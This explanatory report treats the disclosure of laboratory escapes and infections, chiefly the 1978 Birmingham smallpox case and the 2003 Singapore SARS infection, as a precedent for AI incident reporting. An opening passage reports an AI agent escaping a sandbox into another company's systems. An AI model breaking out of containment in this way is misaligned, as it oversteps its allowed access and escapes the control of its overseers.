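# Disclosure of Laboratory Escapes and Laboratory-Acquired Infections as a Precedent for AI Developer Incident Reporting

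## What is a laboratory escape, and who has to be told?

A laboratory escape is the release of a microbe from a laboratory to people, animals or places outside it. Escapes are rarer than laboratory-acquired infections, which people catch through work in or near a laboratory, whether or not the infection spreads further. Hospitals, universities, vaccine factories and military institutes have all had such accidents. Many harmed nobody, but some were fatal, such as the 1978 smallpox accident in Birmingham, and others spread disease widely. More than 10,000 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease usually spread by livestock, after a leak from a vaccine plant in the Chinese city of Lanzhou in 2019.

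How often laboratory escapes and infections happen is uncertain. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, accident databases and online reports and found 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extended the search to 2024 and counted 712 infections. Both figures include only publicly reported accidents, and Blacksell and colleagues warn that theirs may be a small fraction of the total. Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023) reports that many countries have no reporting requirement. Even the people who knew about an accident often had reasons to delay telling anyone.

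AI companies now face a similar choice. A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains the most capable general AI models, and several laws define the group by the computing power used in training. Some of these models work as AI agents, acting by themselves through tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. Developers test them in a sandbox, a closed computer system that should keep their actions from affecting the outside world. In July 2026 an agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of a sandbox and into another firm's systems. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID* reported that security researchers had begun to call this class of failure an "AI lab leak". The phrase is loose, since software does not infect people, but in both cases a private company or a state body may be the only one that knows its own system has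 acted outside its limits, and disclosure would embarrass it. Laboratories have been in that position for decades, so there is a long record of how they handled it.

### Near miss, exposure, infection, escape

Suppose a technician in a university laboratory works with a live strain of influenza. She loads a tube of it into a centrifuge, a machine that spins samples at high speed, and the tube has a hairline crack.

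If she spots the crack before she starts the machine and throws the tube away, she has had a near miss, which is an event that could have caused an infection, a release or another harm but did not. If she overlooks it, the tube leaks, and she breathes in a fine spray when she lifts the lid, she has had an exposure. She has come into contact with the microbe and may or may not fall ill. If she develops influenza from it three days later, she has a laboratory-acquired infection. If her son, who has never been in the building, then catches it from her, the virus has escaped from the laboratory.

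A near miss is easy to confuse with an exposure that makes nobody ill, because both could have caused harm and did not. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, separates them in its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), which defines near misses as incidents without any exposure or release. If somebody breathes in infectious spray, the event is therefore an exposure, even if nobody falls ill. WHO also wants staff to report some near misses that look trivial, such as an unlabelled container in a freezer, because they show that a procedure has failed.

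Most exposures do not lead to infection. Canada requires licensed laboratories to report exposures, and *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counted 781 people exposed in 361 incidents between 2016 and 2022. Of these, 753 (96%) developed no infection. Eight had a confirmed infection that made them ill, 17 had a suspected infection, and three had an infection that only a blood test revealed. Prompt treatment probably explains part of this, since 82% of those exposed received some medical attention within a week. The risk also differs between people in the same room. *Risk Assessment and Virological Monitoring Following an Accidental Exposure* describes a November 2018 spill at a French vaccine plant that exposed five vaccinated workers to poliovirus. Only the most heavily exposed worker went on to shed virus.

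It is harder to see when an infection becomes an escape, because an infected worker goes home at the end of the day. *Facility-Associated Release of Polioviruses into Communities* (Bandyopadhyay, Singh and colleagues, 2019) lists a Dutch case from 1992 that closely resembles the invented one. A 19-month-old boy caught a laboratory strain of poliovirus, and his father worked at a vaccine plant and had a history of accidental exposure to the strain. The boy had respiratory symptoms but no paralysis. Cases like his can be hidden in the figures for infections. The largest *Salmonella* outbreak that Blacksell and colleagues found involved 109 infections among students and staff of microbiology laboratories across 38 US states. Children who lived with someone from those laboratories also fell ill. Strictly, each of those children was evidence of an escape, but nobody had counted them separately.

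An escape need not make anyone ill, either. On 3 April 2017 poliovirus spilled at a Dutch vaccine plant. *Response to a wild poliovirus type 2 (WPV2)-shedding event following accidental exposure* (Duizer, Ruijs and colleagues, 2017) describes how one of the two workers at risk became infected, stayed isolated at home and passed the virus to nobody. Because the virus turned up in sewage samples, outside the laboratory, Blacksell and colleagues count the spill as an escape. They also use the word more widely than most readers would, to include "internal" events in which the microbe never left the laboratory, such as the discovery in 2014 of old vials of smallpox virus in a cold store at the US National Institutes of Health. Without the internal events, their 16 escapes become 12.

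Accounts of these cases often mention the laboratory's biosafety level, a grade from 1 to 4 for the precautions it must take. Each level adds working practices, safety equipment and building features to the one below. Level 1 may require little more than hand-washing and good bench hygiene, while staff at level 4 typically work in sealed suites, many of them in full-body suits with their own air supply. The level follows from a risk assessment, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager, so staff may handle the same organism at different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration. WHO dropped the levels from its 2020 manual because they had encouraged the mistaken belief that a microbe's hazard class determines the laboratory's level, but the United States and other countries still use them.

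Many laboratory infections happen outside high-containment laboratories. About 81% of the infections that Blacksell and colleagues found came from microbes in the second-lowest of four hazard classes, such as *Salmonella*, which thousands of ordinary laboratories handle. By contrast, 12 of the 16 escapes involved microbes in the next class up.

### The chain along which news travels

News of an accident normally starts with the worker at the bench, who knows what happened if she noticed it. She seldom has much power. In the Canadian reports, 74% of the exposed people were technicians and another 10% were students. If she speaks up, she may lose her reputation for careful work, spend weeks in quarantine and possibly lose her job. If she broke a rule, she also has to admit it.

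WHO tells laboratories to report every incident to the appropriate person, "usually a laboratory supervisor", and to keep a written record. The supervisor knows which microbe was in the tube, who else was in the room and whether the procedure was sound. But the supervisor may also have written the procedure or trained the technician, and an investigation could halt the supervisor's own research for months.

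The institution's senior management, which is above him, is responsible for safety and normally takes advice from a biosafety officer, a specialist who oversees precautions across all the laboratories. Management can see whether three small accidents in different rooms were caused by a faulty batch of centrifuge tubes. The institution can lose its licence, research money, a lawsuit or the goodwill of its neighbours, so it has more to lose than the technician. It also has lawyers and a press office to help it decide what to say.

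The next body to be told is the regulator, where there is one. Canadian licence holders must report to the Public Health Agency of Canada, and duties elsewhere vary widely. A regulator can compare hundreds of laboratories, but it relies heavily on what they choose or are required to report. An escape can also damage the regulator's own reputation if it recently inspected the laboratory and found no problems.

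A national government hears of the accident when the regulator thinks it serious enough, or when people outside the laboratory start to fall ill. The government can order quarantines and warn hospitals, but disclosure could hurt its trade, tourism and prestige, and could expose secret military work if the laboratory was doing any. Under the International Health Regulations, which WHO's member states revised in 2005, governments must report certain health events to WHO. WHO can then alert other countries and compare their reports with the government's account. But it needs the government's cooperation to send experts or obtain samples, and could lose that cooperation by contradicting the government in public.

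The public is last in the reporting chain. People near the laboratory know the least about an escape, and they are the only ones in the chain who lose more from silence than from disclosure. Someone with a fever who has never heard of the accident will not mention it to a doctor, and the doctor will not think to ask.

At each step in reporting, the news passes to people who know less about the laboratory work and more about the consequences, and everyone who hears it before the public has some reason to wait a little longer before passing it on. These incentives do not show that anyone in a particular case acted in bad faith. News can also get out by other routes. A sick worker may see a family doctor who tells the health authorities, a journalist may obtain a letter, or another laboratory may recognise the strain. Quite often, the first person who should report an escape says nothing because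 she does not know that anything happened.

### Three delays

Three intervals make it possible to compare accidents. The detection delay runs from an event until its operator or anyone else notices it. The notification delay runs from detection until somebody tells the regulator or the people affected. The publication delay runs from detection until the public learns of the event. The last two overlap, so adding them would count some time twice. Publication can come before notification if a newspaper learns of the event before the regulator does.

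The technician's accident, with dates, would look like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The tube leaks and she breathes in the spray without noticing. |
| 4 June | She has a fever and takes it for ordinary influenza. |
| 6 June | Her son falls ill. |
| 9 June | A hospital test identifies the laboratory's strain, and the hospital tells the university. |
| 11 June | The university tells the regulator. |
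| 30 June | A local newspaper reports the accident. |

The detection delay is eight days, from 1 to 9 June. The notification delay is two days and the publication delay is 21. The university told the regulator quickly, but the virus had reached the technician's son before anyone knew there was anything to report. A stricter notification deadline would not have protected him, because such a deadline binds only people who already know. The delays also depend on which day counts as detection. If the technician had suspected the laboratory as soon as she had a fever, that day would be 4 June. The detection delay would shrink to three days, but the university would look slower, with seven days until notification and 26 until publication. In real cases suspicion and proof often fall on different days, so a delay means little unless its starting day is stated.

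Late detection of this kind is common. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) covers the nine confirmed infections that Canadian laboratories reported in that period. Someone recognised the exposure when it happened in only four cases. The other five were discovered after the workers fell ill, and investigators then used the microbe's incubation period to count back from the first symptoms to the likely accident. Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate, but these were licensed laboratories with a legal duty to report, and in more than half of the cases they did not know of an accident to report until somebody was sick.

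Two Dutch poliovirus cases show how much depends on whether anyone sees the accident. The spill of 3 April 2017 was detected almost immediately. The two workers at risk received hygiene instructions and testing, and the virus appeared in one worker's stool four days after the spill. The scientific account came out on 25 May, 52 days after the spill, though the public may have heard earlier.

In the second case, nobody reported a spill. On 21 November 2022, a routine environmental sample from Dutch sites that handle poliovirus contained a wild strain. *Wild poliovirus type 3 (WPV3)-shedding event following detection in environmental surveillance* (Duizer, Ruijs et al., 2023) reports that investigators screened all 51 employees with access to that strain. On 8 December, 17 days after the sample, they found the infected employee, who stayed in isolation until 11 January. The date of infection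 is unknown, so the detection delay has no starting point, but the other two delays can be counted from 21 November. The journal article appeared on 2 February 2023, so publication took at most 73 days.

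## How was the 1978 Birmingham smallpox case disclosed?

In 1978, the first sign that smallpox virus had escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham Medical School was that a woman who worked one floor above it fell ill. Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer, developed smallpox in August and died on 11 September. The last natural case in the world had occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO was about to certify that smallpox was gone. Only laboratories still held the virus, including one in the Department of Medical Microbiology in Parker's building. The department's head, Professor Henry Bedson, was an internationally recognised expert on poxviruses.

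The health authority told the press about the case within a day of the diagnosis, but outsiders learned much later what the laboratory's staff and inspectors had known beforehand. The fullest account is *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980), from the government inquiry that Shooter led. The university contested the inquiry's criticisms in court, and the magistrates dismissed the case against the university, so the inquiry's findings on working practices remain disputed.

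### A voluntary system with one condition

In early 1973 smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, and two people died. When the government tried to tighten control afterwards, it had no complete list of the laboratories that held dangerous microbes. A working party under Sir George Godber compiled one by questionnaire. It put 39 microbes in a top class, Category A, and found that 115 establishments held at least one and 19 held smallpox virus. For microbes dangerous to people, safety was left entirely to each establishment.

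In May 1975, Godber's group proposed that any laboratory that held or wanted to hold a Category A microbe should apply in confidence to the government, which would take advice from a small panel of experts. The group thought the system could only be voluntary at first and would later need legal force. The panel, called the Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, first met in November 1975 and included Bedson.

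One of the panel's inspectors visited Birmingham for half a day on 4 February 1976. Nobody was working in the smallpox room at the time, although the laboratory's day book later showed that a considerable amount of work was done there that day. The inspector tested the airflow in the safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker, and otherwise relied on talking to Bedson. They did not discuss tissue cultures, which required staff to walk in and out of the smallpox room in the middle of their work. The inspector also did not notice the loose panel on a service duct under the bench, or check the laboratory item by item against Godber's safety code. The laboratory had no airlock, shower or changing room.

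The panel knew about those gaps and still recommended approval. Godber's code allowed it some discretion, and the inspector had given several reasons for using it. Bedson was an experienced and careful virologist, and he would personally supervise the only four people, all named, who would handle smallpox. His department also vaccinated its staff thoroughly, and the region needed somewhere to test suspected cases. In September 1976 the Department of Health and Social Security wrote to Bedson to give its approval and ask him to seek fresh clearance if his staff, facilities or programme of work changed significantly.

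That request was the only safeguard against change. It carried no penalty and left Bedson to decide what was significant, and nobody from the department or the panel went back to check.

The inspector also did not hear about an earlier outbreak. In February 1966 a photographer who worked in the studio that Parker later used fell ill, probably as the first of 73 people in the West Midlands to catch a mild type of smallpox. None of them died. Doctors recognised the disease only in April, after several rounds of infection, and most people assumed that a traveller had brought it in. The university held no formal inquiry. The head of the department at the time was worried enough to ask two outside experts to examine the laboratory's precautions, and they were satisfied.

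Shooter's committee found in the records that laboratory staff had infected thirty culture dishes with the mild type on 7 February 1966 and harvested them on 10 February. The photographer's first symptoms came on 18 February, which fits an infection on either day. The committee thought the laboratory was a likely source but that it was impossible to be sure after twelve years. An American observer had noted in 1966 that nobody had looked for a connection between the ventilation of the two departments. An inspector who knew of that remark in 1976 would have had a reason to examine the ducts.

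### Changes that nobody reported

Much of what the inspector learned in 1976 was wrong by 1978, and some of it may already have been wrong in 1976. A doctoral student who was not one of the four named people told the committee that she had started smallpox work in 1975 and that Bedson had never supervised her while she handled live virus. Bedson had become acting head of the department in October 1975 and then its professor, and teaching and administration took up most of his time.

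The amount of virus also grew. The staff estimated that smallpox work had tripled by March 1977. On 26 May 1978, the laboratory received 22 more strains from St Mary's Hospital Medical School in London, and the pace of work rose again, perhaps tenfold. Bedson had agreed with WHO to end his smallpox research by the end of the year, and the staff seem to have been hurrying to finish. The panel's rules required someone to tell it about the transfer and St Mary's to confirm first that Birmingham worked with such material, but neither happened. The university also did not know about the strains.

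According to the committee, laboratory practice got worse as the quantities rose. Staff sucked infected fluid out of as many as 90 dishes in a session on the open bench, because the safety cabinet was too small. They carried cultures to the incubators and the centrifuge in the outer room without changing their gloves or gowns. The committee learned this by asking the staff, who described their methods step by step, and the 1976 inspector could have asked the same questions.

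The staff could hardly have raised these problems without going through Bedson. One of them was a trainee who came straight from school and was working with smallpox virus nine months later. Bedson was her head of department and also the safety officer for the smallpox laboratory, since the department's two ordinary safety officers were not responsible for it. From 1977 he chaired the university committee that oversaw dangerous microbes, which last met in February of that year, and he sat on the national panel. In the chain described earlier, a worried technician can go over her supervisor's head to a biosafety officer or a regulator, but at Birmingham the supervisor held a post at each of those levels.

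In 1977, somebody in the laboratory dropped a tray of dishes containing vaccinia, the relatively harmless virus used in smallpox vaccine. The staff told Bedson, but the safety officers never heard of it. The committee found no entry in the department's accident records, which covered injuries to staff but not spilled virus. The vaccinia posed little risk to the staff, whom Bedson vaccinated every year or two, but a dropped tray of smallpox virus would have gone through the same reporting system.

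### What WHO saw in May 1978

WHO needed Bedson's research for the campaign against smallpox and paid for part of it, but it also wanted fewer laboratories to hold the virus. In September 1977 it refused to make Birmingham one of its designated centres. Bedson proposed to stop the research at the end of 1978, and WHO agreed.

On 31 March 1978, before a planned inspection, Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, wrote to WHO that it in no way matched WHO's standards for permanent smallpox laboratories and that rebuilding it for a few months' work would make no sense. WHO replied that the expected benefit of the research far exceeded the minimal risk.

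The inspectors came on 4 May and reported "considerable reservations". They wrote that the physical facilities clearly failed to meet WHO's recommendations, and they wanted several changes in practice, including a ban on mouth pipetting, which meant drawing up fluid by mouth through a glass tube. Younger scientists were still learning this old habit. In Medical Independent's *On the results of laboratory accidents* (2021), a columnist recalls that his university taught him to do it and that he was still doing it in 1978, until his boss shouted at him. Bedson replied to the inspectors on 2 June that the lapse had involved an ordinary poxvirus and would not happen again.

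In the same letter he argued that the laboratory posed minimal risk, partly because the scale of its work had declined since 1973. Shooter's committee wrote that it was surprised by this statement and that its own findings did not support it. The 22 new strains had arrived a week before the letter. WHO could not check the statement because its inspectors had visited before the delivery.

WHO's answer, dated 1 August, quoted one of its inspectors, who agreed that the risks were probably minimal but wanted the laboratory either brought up to standard or closed to smallpox work as soon as possible. Bedson was on holiday and received the letter on 24 August. He replied that day that upgrading was out of the question and that he would finish by the end of the year as planned. A few hours later he examined Janet Parker's specimens.

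WHO and Bedson wrote these letters only to each other. WHO sent no copies to the health department, although under its 1977 guidance governments were expected to vouch for the safety of smallpox laboratories. Bedson told neither the health department nor the advisory panel, and he told the university only after Parker's diagnosis. The minutes of his own department's staff committee meeting on 21 June do not mention the inspection or the new strains.

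From the letters, the health department would have learned that an outside body had failed a laboratory the department had approved. It could then have sent somebody to look or withdrawn its approval. The letters would not have directly identified the fault, because WHO's inspectors had missed the ducts and did not comment on the open-bench work that most alarmed Shooter's committee.

### From the first symptoms to the press conference

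Parker felt unwell on 11 August, with a headache and aching muscles, but went to work. A rash appeared on 15 or 16 August. Her doctor prescribed an antibiotic on the 16th. His practice partner saw her two days later, took the rash for a reaction to the antibiotic and stopped the drug.

Everyone in the microbiology department carried a card to show a doctor, saying that they worked close to dangerous microbes, and their family doctors had a similar card on file. The scheme did not cover Parker's department, anatomy, and Shooter's committee concluded that her doctor had no way of knowing that she worked near a smallpox laboratory. The 1966 photographer's doctor had also diagnosed a drug rash. If Parker's doctor had seen a card, he might have suspected smallpox on 16 or 18 August, six to eight days sooner, and before she moved to her parents' house on the 21st.

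Parker was last vaccinated in 1966, and near-complete protection lasts about two years. In July 1973, after the London deaths, the university decided to offer vaccination to every department in the medical school, but anatomy staff could not remember receiving an offer.

Her parents' doctor sent her to East Birmingham Hospital on Thursday 24 August. That evening a consultant, Dr Geddes, took fluid from her blisters to Bedson's laboratory, the regional laboratory for smallpox diagnosis. Bedson examined the fluid under an electron microscope and saw the brick-shaped particles of a poxvirus. His diagnosis was the first evidence against the laboratory he headed, and nothing in the record suggests that he delayed it. Geddes immediately telephoned the Area Medical Officer, the city's chief public health doctor.

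By ten o'clock Parker was on her way to an isolation hospital, and the Area Medical Officer had closed East Birmingham Hospital to new patients. At eleven a doctor arrived at her parents' house, vaccinated them and Parker's husband, and put all three in quarantine. The next day, 25 August, officials held a press conference and, by Geddes's account, gave reporters all the information they had. That afternoon the dean of the medical school agreed to stop work in the smallpox laboratory and to have further specimens tested in London. Public health staff traced and vaccinated Parker's close contacts. Two contacts from the anatomy department were abroad, in the United States and West Germany, and a doctor from the Public Health Laboratory Service agreed to tell the authorities there. More than 300 people went into quarantine. Parker's mother developed a mild case on 7 September and recovered.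 Nobody else caught the disease. On the day Parker died, a hospital spokesman said that 260 others were clear of infection, according to LBC/IRN's *Birmingham smallpox outbreak* (1978), a record of a radio interview.

After the diagnosis, Bedson attended the emergency meetings, and on 28 August he sat on a five-member committee that the university and the health authority had set up to find the source. Another member was a senior lecturer who also had access to the smallpox room. Bedson told the committee that neither the nature of the work nor the personnel had changed for several months and that he knew of no unusual incident. The first statement is hard to reconcile with the jump in output since May, although he may have meant that the kind of work was the same. He also told the committee about WHO's inspection and latest letter. The health department learned of the inspection from the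 committee's report and then asked WHO for the correspondence.

The local inquiry went no further because on 30 August the Secretary of State for Social Services, David Ennals, asked Shooter to lead a national one. Bedson took his own life and died on 6 September, five days before Parker. Shooter's committee could not speak to either of them. It said Bedson had conflicting responsibilities as a researcher, head of department, safety supervisor and government adviser, and expressed deep regret at his death.

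The national inquiry was not fully independent either. Four of its six members belonged to the advisory panel that had recommended the laboratory's approval. The inquiry nevertheless called the panel's recommendation wrong and blamed poor knowledge of the laboratory, a failure to foresee change and a mistaken use of discretion.

### The source and the route

The committee was certain that the virus came from the Birmingham laboratory. Nobody had reported a case of smallpox anywhere for ten months. Laboratories in Liverpool and London isolated virus from Parker and her mother, and Professor Keith Dumbell of St Mary's compared the samples with known strains. Both women had a virus indistinguishable from Abid, a strain taken from a three-year-old boy in Pakistan in 1970. Abid had reached Birmingham in the delivery of 26 May, and laboratory staff had worked with it on several days in late July.

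The committee also tested other explanations. It asked microbiology staff about feverish illnesses in July, had blood from 90 staff and 200 laboratory monkeys examined, and looked for evidence that somebody had taken virus out of the building. It found no support for any of these explanations. Virus left in the studio from the 1966 outbreak could not have been the source, because that outbreak involved a different type of smallpox.

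How the virus got from the laboratory to Parker is much less clear. There is no evidence that she ever went into it. The committee thought she had most probably breathed in virus that rose through a service duct. The duct ran from the outer laboratory to a room about eight feet above, where she used a telephone several times a day to order supplies. Investigators released harmless tracers in the laboratory and recovered them in the telephone room. The flow was much smaller when the safety cabinet's fan was running, as it was supposed to be during smallpox work. The committee admitted that it knew of no proven case in which smallpox from laboratory cultures had infected anyone through the air, and that some experts doubted it could happen.

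The committee also considered that a colleague might have carried the virus to Parker. This colleague visited the outer laboratory on most days, left without washing their hands, and went to see Parker at least once in the last week of July. The committee preferred the duct explanation because it would explain why only Parker fell ill.

The events of 25 July are weak evidence that the virus reached Parker through the duct. The committee pointed out that she placed an unusually large number of telephone orders that day, and that staff handled the Abid strain on the 24th and 25th. But by the committee's figures, smallpox symptoms appear 7 to 17 days after infection, and usually 10 to 12. Parker fell ill on 11 August, 17 days after 25 July, which is the very end of the range. The usual interval would put her infection between 30 July and 1 August. Staff handled the strain again on 28 July and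 1 August, and she was still using the telephone daily, so the duct remains a possible route.

The Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, prosecuted the university under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. Birmingham magistrates heard extensive evidence and argument about the cause of the outbreak, then dismissed the case without publishing their reasons. The university took the result to mean that it was in no way at fault and that much of the committee's assessment was substantially incorrect. Patrick Jenkin, who had succeeded Ennals, did not take sides in his foreword to the published report, writing that the way in which the infection had occurred "remained unexplained".

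The dismissal came without reasons, so it is poor evidence about the science. The magistrates could have thought the duct theory unproven, or the university's precautions reasonable, and still believed that the virus came from the floor below. The match with the Abid strain does not depend on the duct theory, and Jenkin's foreword mentions no other possible source.

### A report that the prosecution held back

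Parliament received very little detail in the autumn. Hansard (1978), the official record of its debates, shows that on 21 November 1978 a health minister named Moyle told MPs that Parker had worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory, that she had died and that an inquiry was under way. He said he was satisfied with what was being done about safety at such laboratories. He did not mention WHO's inspection, although the department already had the correspondence.

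Ennals wanted to publish Shooter's report as soon as he had it, but his lawyers told him that he could not while the prosecution was pending. He said in a written answer that he would meanwhile send copies in confidence to the employer and the unions (Hansard, *Smallpox Birmingham*). Shooter delivered the report on 21 December 1978. Ennals later explained that copies went the same day to the university, the Health and Safety Executive, WHO, the Trades Union Congress and the unions directly concerned, so that they could act on any dangers it described (Hansard, 1979).

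One of those unions was the Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs, whose general secretary, Clive Jenkins, had told Ennals on 14 December that his own lawyers saw no obstacle to publication. The union's president later said that the union had refused a copy on confidential terms. The covering letter, which Ennals read into the record (Hansard, 1979), said that the report was for the recipients' "information and use" and explained the legal advice. It contained no request to keep the contents secret.

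Jenkins gave the report to the press. The exact day is uncertain, but LBC/IRN's *Smallpox outbreak* (1979), a catalogue entry for a radio report, shows that the leak was already news on 4 January, two weeks after the copies went out. Ten days later, in an interview listed in LBC/IRN's *Smallpox outbreak* (1979), Jenkins called for a public inquiry into laboratory safety.

The Attorney-General considered referring the leak for prosecution under the Official Secrets Act but decided not to (Hansard, 1979). The university thought the publicity endangered its defence. On 22 January the High Court allowed it to seek an order stopping the magistrates' case. Ennals said this was presumably because the court thought a fair trial was no longer possible.

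When Ennals made a statement to the House of Commons on the report early in 1979, the Speaker ruled that MPs could not mention the university's part in the affair because the case was before the courts. Newspapers had already printed the details. In Hansard's *Smallpox Birmingham*, the Birmingham MP Jeff Rooker complained that a "tinpot prosecution", which might end in a £1,000 fine, was keeping the official text from the public. He also said that the head of a television company had vetoed a programme that would have told Birmingham viewers what was in the report.

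The delay mattered more to the public than to laboratories. By 16 January 1979 the department had sent the report to every laboratory on its list of Category A holders and asked them to consider the safety points and declare any changes in their work. Inspectors had begun new visits, and some laboratories had to improve their procedures at once. People who lived near those laboratories had no official document, and without the leak they would have kept relying on statements like the one in November. The leak did not stop the magistrates from hearing the case. It may have made the university's position harder, but the dismissal suggests that the harm was not decisive.

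Jenkin learned on 25 June 1980 that the legal obstacle had gone, and told the Commons the next day in reply to a question from Moyle, who was now in opposition. According to Hansard (1980), Moyle's question referred to an admission of liability by the university. Jenkin did not address this, and his foreword reported only the university's view that it was blameless. The government's catalogue lists the House of Commons' *Report of the investigation into the cause of the 1978 Birmingham smallpox* (1980) as published on 24 July 1980.

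| What people had to learn | First noticed | Who was told, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker's infection | 24 August 1978, 24 to 30 days after a probable infection in the last week of July | Health authority, the same evening | Hours |
| Parker's infection | 24 August 1978 | Public, at a press conference on 25 August | 1 day |
| WHO's criticism of the laboratory | 4 May 1978 | University, after the diagnosis on 24 August | At least 112 days |
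| WHO's criticism of the laboratory | 4 May 1978 | Health department, after the local committee met on 28 August | At least 116 days |
| The inquiry's account of the case | Counted from 24 August 1978 | Public, through the leak, by 4 January 1979 | At most 133 days |
| The inquiry's account of the case | Counted from 24 August 1978 | Public, officially, on 24 July 1980 | 700 days |

Under the definitions used for the other cases, Birmingham had a detection delay of 24 to 30 days (13 if counted from Parker's first symptoms), a notification delay of a few hours and a publication delay of one day. This was one of the fastest disclosures on record for a fatal escape, and a deadline for reporting infections would have made no difference. The long delays were in disclosing the state of the laboratory, which no legally binding rule required anyone to report.

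 The speed also owed something to the disease, since a hospital that finds smallpox in a patient cannot easily keep it quiet.

### Making notification compulsory

Shooter's committee made eleven recommendations. The most far-reaching was to replace the voluntary system with regulations requiring laboratories to notify the Health and Safety Executive, the advisory panel and the health departments before they held or handled a Category A microbe, with details of the proposed work. The committee also wanted a yearly review of every such laboratory, immediate notice of significant changes in staff, facilities or work, and inspectors who interviewed staff and read the laboratory's records. It said universities should handle all dealings with outside bodies on safety centrally, so that a critical letter could no longer reach one professor and go no further.

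The Executive already had the power under the 1974 Act to enter laboratories and enforce safety. The committee complained that the authorities depended on laboratories to volunteer the facts needed to decide when to use that power.

Ennals accepted the substance of the report in his statement early in 1979. He promised regulations on notification and said that a licensing system would probably replace voluntary approval. The government could introduce both under the existing Act of Parliament. He also agreed to annual reviews, and to reconsider the panel's membership so that it would represent laboratory workers and the wider public. In his foreword of July 1980, Jenkin wrote that the government had acted on some of the recommendations and was still consulting on others.

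Even in full, the proposed duty covered dangerous work but not accidents. It would have required Bedson to declare the 22 strains and the student's role. The committee said only that laboratories should record all spills, whether or not anyone was hurt, and it left that advice out of its formal list. Under the committee's proposals, the department would have recorded the dropped tray of 1977 in its own accident book but would not have had to tell a regulator.

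## How were the SARS laboratory infections of 2003 and 2004 found and reported?

In Birmingham, once a doctor suspected smallpox, microscopy confirmed it the same evening. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which is caused by a coronavirus, is harder to spot because for days it looks like influenza or an ordinary pneumonia. The disease appeared in southern China in November 2002, and 29 countries reported more than 8,000 cases and 774 deaths to WHO. On 5 July 2003, WHO announced that the chain of transmission between people had broken.

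*Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS* counts 17 confirmed SARS infections after WHO's announcement and links 13 of them to laboratories. Six of the 13 were laboratory workers, one in Singapore, one in Taiwan and four in Beijing. The other seven were infected in a chain that began with one of the Beijing workers. None of the three laboratories reported an infection before a hospital recognised one.

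### Singapore: a student who did not work on SARS

The Singapore patient was a 27-year-old in the third year of a microbiology doctorate at the National University of Singapore. He studied West Nile virus, which mosquitoes carry. According to DRASTIC's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, he had worked with a weakened strain and wanted to compare it with a more dangerous one from New York. His university had no level 3 laboratory for that work, so he arranged to use one at the Environmental Health Institute, a government laboratory that mainly studied mosquito-borne diseases. The institute also held SARS virus. According to the Singapore Government's *ENV/NEA Statement on Report of the Review Panel on New SARS Case*, it had agreed during the epidemic to grow live virus for researchers developing diagnostic kits.

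DRASTIC, a group of researchers who investigate the origins of the virus behind COVID-19, argues a case about laboratory safety and relies heavily on press reports, but its account of the Singapore infection matches the official one and adds detail. The student had 20 minutes of training before he first entered the level 3 room. On Saturday 23 August 2003 he spent another 20 minutes there alone, moving virus from a tube into vials, while the technician who had prepared the tube was at a staff meeting. The vials later tested positive for both SARS virus and West Nile virus.

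The Singapore patient developed a fever and muscle pain on the evening of 26 August 2003. Over the next week he went to his general practitioner, the emergency department at Singapore General Hospital and a Chinese physician, and none of them recognised SARS. He returned to the hospital on 3 September, still feverish, and was admitted. Staff who interviewed him learned that he had been in a laboratory where other people worked with SARS virus, and they took samples. The tests came back positive on 8 September, and the health ministry announced the result the next day, according to CIDRAP News' *Singapore man acquired SARS in government lab, panel says* (2003).

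The student does not seem to have hidden anything. As far as he knew, he had handled only West Nile virus. The institute had no routine way of learning that he was ill, because it neither required health checks nor followed up with the people who used its laboratories.

WHO's *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003) describes the case as "rapidly detected" by the hospital's surveillance. Singapore had kept watching for SARS after its last case in May, as Senio (2003) notes in *Recent Singapore SARS case a laboratory accident*. But 13 days passed between the student's first fever and the positive test, and the same hospital's emergency department had seen him during that time. The hospital's main achievement was asking him where he worked. Even after the test, WHO said the case did not fit its profile of SARS, according to Arab News' *Singapore Labs Investigated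 in Mystery SARS Case*.

*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 84 contacts of the student: 42 at work, 32 in hospital, eight at home and two elsewhere. Of these, 25 went into home quarantine, which The Scientist's *WHO to assess SARS risk in Singapore labs* reported would last for two incubation periods, until 22 September. None of the contacts fell ill with SARS. The student recovered, and the ministry ordered him to quarantine at home for 14 days after leaving hospital.

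A junior health minister, Balaji Sadasivan, told reporters that the government wanted an external review in addition to the internal one already under way. On 15 September the Singapore Ministry of Health's *Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (2003) announced an 11-member panel under Antony Della-Porta, an Australian biosafety expert from WHO. Three other members came from abroad, two of them from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The seven local members included the head of the virology laboratory at Singapore General Hospital and a scientist from the Defence Science Organisation. This created a conflict of interest because the panel inspected laboratories at both institutions, and the panel reduced it by having the four foreign experts make the visits and conduct the interviews.

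*Biosafety and SARS Incident in Singapore* (Della-Porta, Chew and colleagues, 2003) traces the student's infection to the laboratory. His blood showed a fresh infection, so he was unlikely to have carried the virus since the epidemic. Infection by another person also seemed unlikely, because he knew of no contact with a SARS patient and the one colleague who had been ill tested negative. The institute worked with a single strain of SARS virus, and when the panel had about 91% of the genome from the student's virus, that strain was the closest match. CDC's *Review Panel Concludes that Laboratory was Source of SARS-CoV Infection* attributes the few differences to mutations in the laboratory or in the patient.

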